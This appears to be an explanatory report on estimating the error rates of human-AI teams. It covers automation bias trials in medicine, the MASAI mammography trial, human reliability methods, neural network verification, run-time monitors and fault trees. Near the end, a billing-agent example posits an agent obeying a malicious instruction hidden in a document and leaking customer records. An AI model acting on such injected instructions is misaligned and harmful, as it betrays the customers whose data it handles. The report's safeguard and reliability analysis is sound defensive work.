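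False alarms can weaken a person's response to correct warnings. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites 15 uses of face recognition at public events by police in South Wales. The system correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. An officer who has seen about ten false alarms for every true one has good reason to doubt the next. False alarms can therefore contribute to missed hazards, which Radpour treats as the real danger, while treating false alarms mainly as a nuisance.

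The effect on Radpour's laboratory pair could be large. Suppose their errors are independent, but the researcher dismisses half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards that the researcher hasn't noticed. The pair then misses 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 13 percent of hazards instead of 6. If the researcher also becomes less watchful and misses 31 percent of hazards before any warning instead of 20, the pair misses about 20 percent, the same as the researcher would have missed without the AI.

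Even a correct recommendation can be useless under time pressure. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an air traffic controller whose AI suggests a new landing order after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. If the suggestion takes too long to understand, the controller may ignore it, and after several such experiences may stop reading suggestions altogether, which wastes the correct ones. The controller may instead accept the suggestion without understanding it, and a controller who does this every time will let through all of the AI's mistakes.

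### Human reliability analysis

Engineers in the nuclear industry have estimated human error rates for decades, using methods known as human reliability analysis. The best known is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, whose handbook dates from 1983. An analyst divides a job into small tasks, assigns each a nominal error probability, and then adjusts it for factors such as stress, training, available time and the design of the controls. In SPAR-H, another method, the nominal probability of an error in carrying out an action is 0.001. If the analyst judges that stress makes an error five times as likely and that a poor display doubles that probability, the estimate becomes 0.01.

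The analyst must also allow for one failure making the next more likely. Suppose one operator sets a valve and another checks it, and each alone would fail with probability k = 0.01. THERP offers five levels of dependence:

| Dependence | Chance that the check fails, given that the setting was wrong | With k = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
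| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The choice between zero and high dependence changes the answer fiftyfold, so the evidence behind these formulas matters. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, say the formulas had no documented basis. Each formula is a weighted average of the failure probability under independence and certain failure. The weights on certain failure (5, 14 and 50 percent) were assumptions that, according to the handbook, later analysts should revise, but engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years.

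Yang and Park estimated the weights from students who ran a simulated reactor startup. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent. These figures probably overstate the dependence. Each rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and the published list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure. The calculation also uses a basic error rate of 0.1 percent, although the students failed the first action of a pair between 6 and 33 percent of the time. With a basic rate of 10 percent, the lowest estimate would fall from 20 to 11 percent.

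With a newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts examine how the first failure changes the context for people's later actions. This is closer to what analysts of AI supervision need, because a wrong answer from an AI changes what its supervisor sees and expects.

Analysts can still divide work involving AI into tasks, consider stress and time, and estimate how likely a check is to fail after an earlier error. But they can't reuse THERP's numbers, which describe plant operators following written procedures. There is no comparable nominal error rate for judging whether a contract summary is adequate. How far a supervisor depends on an AI also varies with the AI's track record and may change after an update. THERP's formulas don't cover a supervisor who is unusually good at the cases the AI gets wrong, because they assume that an earlier error either has no effect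 on the chance of a later one or raises it. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) lists how to include AI in the calculation among the unsolved problems. A certifier should therefore ask for error rates measured on people doing the actual task with the actual AI, and use handbook figures only for a rough first estimate.

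### Conditions for beating both partners

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi work out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, which they call synergy. Their paper, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), covers yes-or-no decisions in which a person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. They code each case with three digits, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. In a 101 case, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the first answer.

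Cases where the final decision and the AI are both right or both wrong cancel out when their accuracies are compared, which leaves

final accuracy − AI's accuracy = P(101) − P(010) + P(001) − P(110).

In the same way,

final accuracy − person's accuracy = P(011) − P(100) + P(001) − P(110).

If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the last two terms in each line are zero. Synergy then requires that people be right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI, and that the AI be right more often than wrong when they defer to it. If the AI is more accurate than the people, the first requirement is enough. The theorem shows which decisions matter, but not how to improve them.

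Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies of doctors, five of which used a simulated AI. The doctors did better with the AI than alone in all seven, but the joint system beat both partners in only three. The largest gain, 9 percentage points for spinal X-rays, comes from just 12 images. Counts from two of the other studies give the following measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Colorectal lesions | Knee scans |
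|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the better partner | Final accuracy minus the higher of the two separate accuracies | +3.4 points | −3.0 points |
| Over-reliance | When only the person was right at first, how often the person switched to the wrong answer | 36% | 9% |
| Under-reliance | When only the AI was right, how often the person kept the wrong answer | 23% | 84% |
| AI errors caught | Share of all the AI's errors where the final decision was right | 42% | 66% |

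The knee radiologists caught more of the AI's errors but gained less from it. A person can catch errors by ignoring the AI, so the share of errors caught means little unless it is compared with the person's accuracy on the same cases before seeing the AI's answers. These radiologists were already right on 73 percent of the cases the AI got wrong before they saw its answers.

In the four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Counts from Campagner and colleagues show that when the AI was right and the doctors were wrong, the doctors kept their own answer 59 to 84 percent of the time. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 9 to 16 percent of the time. This suggests that the doctors trusted the AI too little, rather than falling into the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI weakens people's willingness to correct it. Advice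 to make doctors more sceptical could therefore reduce accuracy further.

The doctors in the colorectal study answered before seeing the AI's output, so the study can also separate the effect of shared difficulty from the AI's influence. The doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 13 percent of cases, compared with the 6.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.36, so the 0.3 in the laboratory example is realistic.

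| Doctors' error rate | Before seeing the AI's answer | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 14% | 5.5% |
| AI wrong | 48% | 58% |

The final error rates differ by 53 points, but 34 of those points were present before the doctors saw the AI's answer. Someone who had only the final decisions would blame automation bias for a gap that was mostly due to hard cases. A THERP-style estimate also depends on which of the doctors' initial error rates is used as k. With their average rate of 23 percent, the 58 percent in the table implies a dependence weight of 46 percent, close to THERP's "high". With their 48 percent rate on the same cases, the weight is 20 percent.

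### The organisation around them

A study of one person and one AI leaves out whoever sets the workload, chooses the alarm threshold and decides what happens after a mistake. Dietterich argues that in high-risk work the whole organisation, people and AI together, has to be reliable.

The argument draws on a debate that followed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have catastrophic accidents. These are systems whose interactions are complex and tightly coupled, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises the theory. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. They called them high-reliability organisations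 and described five shared habits:

- Staff study every failure and near miss, and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They seek several explanations for an event, from people with different training.
- A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising responses to surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and stop operations, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following a fixed reporting line.

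Dietterich wants AI systems designed to support these habits, for example by watching for near misses and sending each problem to the person best able to handle it. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) extends the idea to organising AI agents.

Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be made reliable. The South Wales police could perhaps manage 2,451 false alarms if staff checked each one and looked for patterns among them. The same face recognition software could be dangerous in a body camera, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to do either.

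Another proposal is to have AI monitor the team for overconfidence and complacency and give it the power to halt operations. The monitor would also make errors, and after many needless halts, staff might learn to work around it.

Research on high-reliability organisations gives a certifier things to look for but no failure rate. It consists largely of case studies of organisations with good safety records, so it can't show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. One of those habits, record-keeping, would let an organisation calculate every measure in this section from its own work, provided it recorded each person's first judgement, the AI's answer, the final decision and, later, the correct answer.

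## Experiments and trials with people using AI

Researchers can also measure joint errors by experiment, without waiting for an organisation's records. Usually, people do a task alone and with AI, the AI does it alone, and the researchers compare the three scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

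### Comparisons with the better partner

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

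The loss came from tasks where the AI alone did better than people alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified 81 percent of the birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

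The type of task mattered too. People scored 0.27 below the better partner when they chose between fixed options, and 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

These AI systems are now old, and most of the tasks were artificial. The loss was also less clear in the later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall gain or loss.

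Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with papers published up to October 2026. The loss was still there:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

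The brackets give 95 percent intervals. They overlap, so the loss hasn't clearly grown. The second figure for generative AI comes from just 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss falls to 0.20.

Both analyses probably overstate the loss somewhat, because they compare the joint score with the higher of two noisy scores. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 70 percent of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 71.7 percent, so a combination that was also right 70 percent of the time would seem to lose about 1.7 points.

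AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. A model from another company checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the 3/n rule, up to 10 percent of the papers in the analysis could still contain such an error, or more if the checking model missed some.

Nobody knows yet whether the result holds for the newest models. The 2026 paper gives no separate figure for models released in 2025 and 2026, and it includes only peer-reviewed work, which lags well behind the technology. For example, one radiology experiment published in 2026 used GPT-4. But there is reason to expect the loss to continue, because it arises mainly on tasks where the AI alone does better than the person alone, and there are more of these tasks as models improve.

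*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnosis with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having a person review every answer. In the 2026 analysis, joint performance was better in experiments where each handled different parts. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

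Average scores also don't show how a gain or loss arises, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues. A certifier needs to know how often people accept the AI's mistakes, and researchers can measure that only if they know which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Experiments with planted errors

The simplest way for experimenters to know which AI suggestions are wrong is to plant the mistakes themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

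| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the cases incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps don't measure the harm from bad advice alone, because a correct suggestion also raises accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

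Doctors are also vulnerable to AI errors when they are free to ignore the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. The researchers gave half of the doctors error-free recommendations and inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

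Doctors given error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, while doctors given flawed advice did so in 76.1 percent. The second figure includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did overall, it was right in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors, a fall of 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice had no effect on those who didn't consult it, the fall among those who did was about 41 points.

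The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with this flawed assistant did worse than they would have done alone. Wrong advice still affected doctors who had 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Explanations are the most studied remedy, but the results conflict. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, the gain over working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers.

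The format of an AI's explanation may affect how accurately doctors diagnose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats. The researchers added no errors to these answers because GPT-4 already made enough mistakes.

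| Format | GPT-4 correct | Doctors' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that doctors followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked and justified | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Doctors followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with this reasoning as with almost no explanation (last column), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors spot its mistakes. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that controlled for this. It had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was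 right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but that comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed most.

The ranked list did much worse, perhaps because five named options look complete and doctors are less likely to think of a sixth. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases per format, and those cases differed between formats, so the percentages are rough. A doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis could also replace it with another wrong one.

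Warnings about individual answers are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used almost the same design as the Pakistani trial, with 72 trained physicians, ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

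The trial can't show which part of the display helped. It may also overstate how well the method works, because other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher inserted into a good answer more easily than one they would make themselves. A panel of models might well have shown a green light for a wrong answer to the spatial prompt that 15 of 18 models failed in *Humanity's First Exam*.

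Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This would keep their first judgement independent, but it could also make them less willing to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Making people judge first might therefore help them catch a larger share of the AI's errors and still lower their overall accuracy, so experimenters should report both measures.

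### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed real patients for two years, whereas planted-error experiments measure a single decision under artificial conditions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram.

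*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a new procedure for reading breast cancer screening examinations. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

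Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the final results:

| Measure | With AI | Standard | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
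| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The AI procedure found 76 more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. That doesn't prove it missed fewer dangerous cancers. Some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and radiologists might have found others at the next screening, still in time to treat them. Nobody can count the missed cancers at the time of screening, because doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look clear.

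The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others started or grew quickly afterwards. Because the trial assigned women to the two procedures at random, new cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so a real difference in interval cancers would reflect misses.

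The AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the standard group about 93. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20 percent increase in interval cancers. The procedure passed because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18 percent increase. But with so few cancers, the 12 percent fall could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls it nonsignificant. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes it as a clinically relevant improvement, which is more than the trial can support. A trial with a good chance of confirming a 12 percent reduction would need more than a million women.

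The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but part of the increase comes from cancers that would probably not have come to light within two years. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves about 65 extra cancers. These raise the sensitivity whether or not finding them helped the women. Without them, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77 percent. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer didn't increase, so many of them were probably worth finding early. Results from later screening rounds would help settle this, because cancers found early in the AI group should be missing from its next round.

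MASAI tested radiologists and software as a joint system. Besides adding the software, the researchers changed the number of readers, the order in which readers saw the evidence and the rule for recalling patients, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. A clinic that installs the same program but shows radiologists the software's marks from the start, or has one radiologist read everything, is using a different system and can't rely on MASAI's results. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations. Those women got the standard reading but still counted in the AI group, so the results also reflect software failures.

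*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and the detection rate rose by about 4 percent. In a Korean study where a single radiologist used AI support, the rate rose by 14 percent. The review advises against averaging these figures with MASAI's because the studies addressed different questions.

The results also come from one country, one make of mammography machine and sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced. The AI was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and the interval-cancer results came out more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. Any clinic using a later version needs a reason to believe it is at least as good as the one tested.

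### Colonoscopy without the AI

A trial like MASAI doesn't show how using AI affects doctors' own skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an effect at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

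The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

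This was an observational study, with no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could explain some of the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient did not change. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to compare.

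Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they expected a prompt, rather than because they had lost skill. In one of several published letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who use AI shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with it switched off.

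Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, as if the doctors were looking for its markings instead of polyps. They are most concerned about trainees, who may never learn to search the image thoroughly.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials. They also point out that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. In twenty randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 points, but the doctors may have done worse without AI because they had grown used to it. If this lowered their unaided rate by six points, the true gain over their earlier unaided performance would be only about two.

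MASAI could have the same problem. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people read with and without AI. This removes differences in skill between the groups, but if working with AI made the radiologists less careful when reading without it, the standard group's results would be worse. The clinics could check by comparing that group's detection rate with their rate from before the trial.

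### Rare errors, rare harm and slow change

The planted-error experiments used far more errors than a good AI makes. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists got wrong suggestions in 30 percent of cases after the first ten. In Pakistan, the doctors given flawed advice got it in 50 percent of cases. People tend to be less vigilant when errors are rare, so they probably catch a smaller share of them in real work. But they may also take more care with a real patient than with a written case, which could raise that share.

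Employers could measure how often reviewers catch errors when errors are as rare as in real work by planting errors in routine work, provided they remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. If one answer in 1,000 contained a planted error, 50 reviewers who each checked 100 answers a day would see about 100 planted errors in 20 working days. If they caught 70, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, or more if the reviewers differed greatly from one another.

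Trials with real patients avoid artificial errors, but they need very many people to measure rare harm. The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20 percent increase in an event that happens to fewer than 2 in 1,000. To rule out the same increase in a harm that affects one patient in 100,000, a trial of the same design would need about 18 million people.

For catastrophic failures, a certifier has to multiply the AI's error rate by the share of planted errors that people miss. This assumes that people catch catastrophic errors as often as planted ones. Since the same cases tend to be hard for both people and the AI, the certifier should ask for planted errors that resemble the AI's most serious real ones.

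Measuring changes in skill requires a longer study with a comparison group. Hospitals that plan to introduce an AI could do so in random order over several years and test their doctors without it at regular intervals. Results from the hospitals still waiting would show how much performance changes for other reasons. Doctors who train with AI from the start have no earlier unaided performance to compare with, so researchers would have to compare them with doctors who train without it, while enough doctors still do.

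## Proofs, fault trees and safety cases

Some failures are too rare for any test, trial or record of use to show how often they happen. Engineers then have to estimate the failure rate from other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about one component, measured failure rates for others, or expert judgement. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions that connect this evidence to the whole system.

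### What a proof about a neural network covers

In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a neural network f, the property is usually that the output f(x) lies within an allowed set Y for every input x in a region X. The program searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in X, which testing a sample of inputs cannot establish.

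Many of these networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 2 and outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation bounds the output between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is below 1, the second term is zero and the output is x, which is below 1. If x is 1 or more, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1 for any x between 0 and 2.

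The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, the zero-failure bound would be about two failures per million encounters.

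Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units being on or off, but their program could rule out most of them without examining them one by one. The results for seven of the properties were:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
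| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | The network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | The network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on the one network checked |
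| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked |

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The property in that row poorly described what engineers wanted.

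### From a proof to safe behaviour

None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work, because it depends on how both aircraft move after the advice. A sensor could also report the wrong distance, or the intruder could turn unexpectedly. A proof rules out one possible cause of a collision, and engineers still have to estimate the probability of the others.

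The verifier may also be wrong. The ACAS Xu proofs used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge doesn't guarantee a correct result. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 8 of 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such faulty answer and 3,164 correct ones, while the tool in fourth place gave 94 faulty answers. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can miss an error that every tool makes. In the long term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

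Verification now works on networks much larger than those of ACAS Xu. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the properties covered only small pixel changes to particular images. Obtaining such guarantees still reduces accuracy. One network, trained to make verification easier, classified 84 percent of a set of small test images correctly. For 66 percent, the verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 0.8 percent of its range. A network trained for changes four times as large classified 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent.

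Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case, so it needs to exploit some structure in the inputs or the model.

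Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers can't yet handle a full language model. They checked single layers of small ones, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, to see how closely a more interpretable network matched each layer when words were replaced by synonyms. Combining these results into a proof about the whole model requires the inputs covered at each layer to include everything the previous layer can produce. At one layer of GPT-2, the sets they could verify were about five times too small. Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed the model's next-token prediction 21 percent of the time, so it is impossible to prove that synonyms never change this model's prediction.

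Even a perfect verifier would need a mathematical definition of the property, and nobody has one for "gives no harmful advice". Researchers have verified small filters that classify a sentence after another model has turned it into a list of numbers. The proof covers only the lists in a box around those of known paraphrases, so it doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose list falls outside the box.

### A simple controller as backup

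Engineers can avoid verifying a complicated controller by limiting what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks a learned controller and switches to a simple backup before the system reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe. Engineers verify only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism.

Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ahead ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. A monitor that brakes whenever an obstacle is within 2.2 metres will stop the robot in time, whatever the learned controller outputs.

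This argument assumes that the obstacle is stationary, the brakes work and the monitor measures the distance correctly. If the monitor and the learned controller use the same camera software, neither will detect an obstacle that the software misses. The backup must also have a safe action available. A robot on a pavement can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash.

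For more complicated machines, engineers have to compute the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The verification competition includes nine control tasks of this kind, in which a network marks out a safe region and the verifier must prove that the system can never leave it. The system's state in these tasks consists of only two to six numbers.

A cruder version is possible with software agents. A payment program can cap transfers at $500 a day, whatever the agent requests. The cap limits direct losses without anyone having to understand the agent's reasoning, provided the agent has no other way to make payments. This approach works only for harms that a simple rule can detect.

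### Fault trees and shared causes

A backup reduces the failure rate only if it works when the main system fails. To calculate the combined effect, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts with the event they want to avoid and traces it back to its causes. The calculation is similar to the one for parts in series and parallel. If any one of several unlikely causes is enough to produce the event, engineers add their probabilities. If several failures must happen together, they multiply the probability of one failure by the probability of each of the others, given the failures already included.

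Suppose a company's billing agent handles 10 million tasks a year, and the company wants to avoid sending a customer's records to a stranger. The agent picks the wrong address in 4 tasks out of 10,000, and obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document in 1 out of 10,000. It therefore tries to send 5,000 wrong messages a year. The company has two safeguards, an address check and a language model that reads each message. Both consult the customer list, and each misses 1 wrong message in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same wrong message one time in a million, and the company leaks records about once in 200 years.

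Now suppose that, like the gas alarm's detectors, the safeguards share 10 percent of their failures, in this case because of errors in the customer list. The chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008,

or about one in 10,000. The company now has a leak every two years. A third safeguard that uses the same list would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Reducing the shared portion from 10 percent to 1 percent would help far more, cutting leaks to about one in 18 years.

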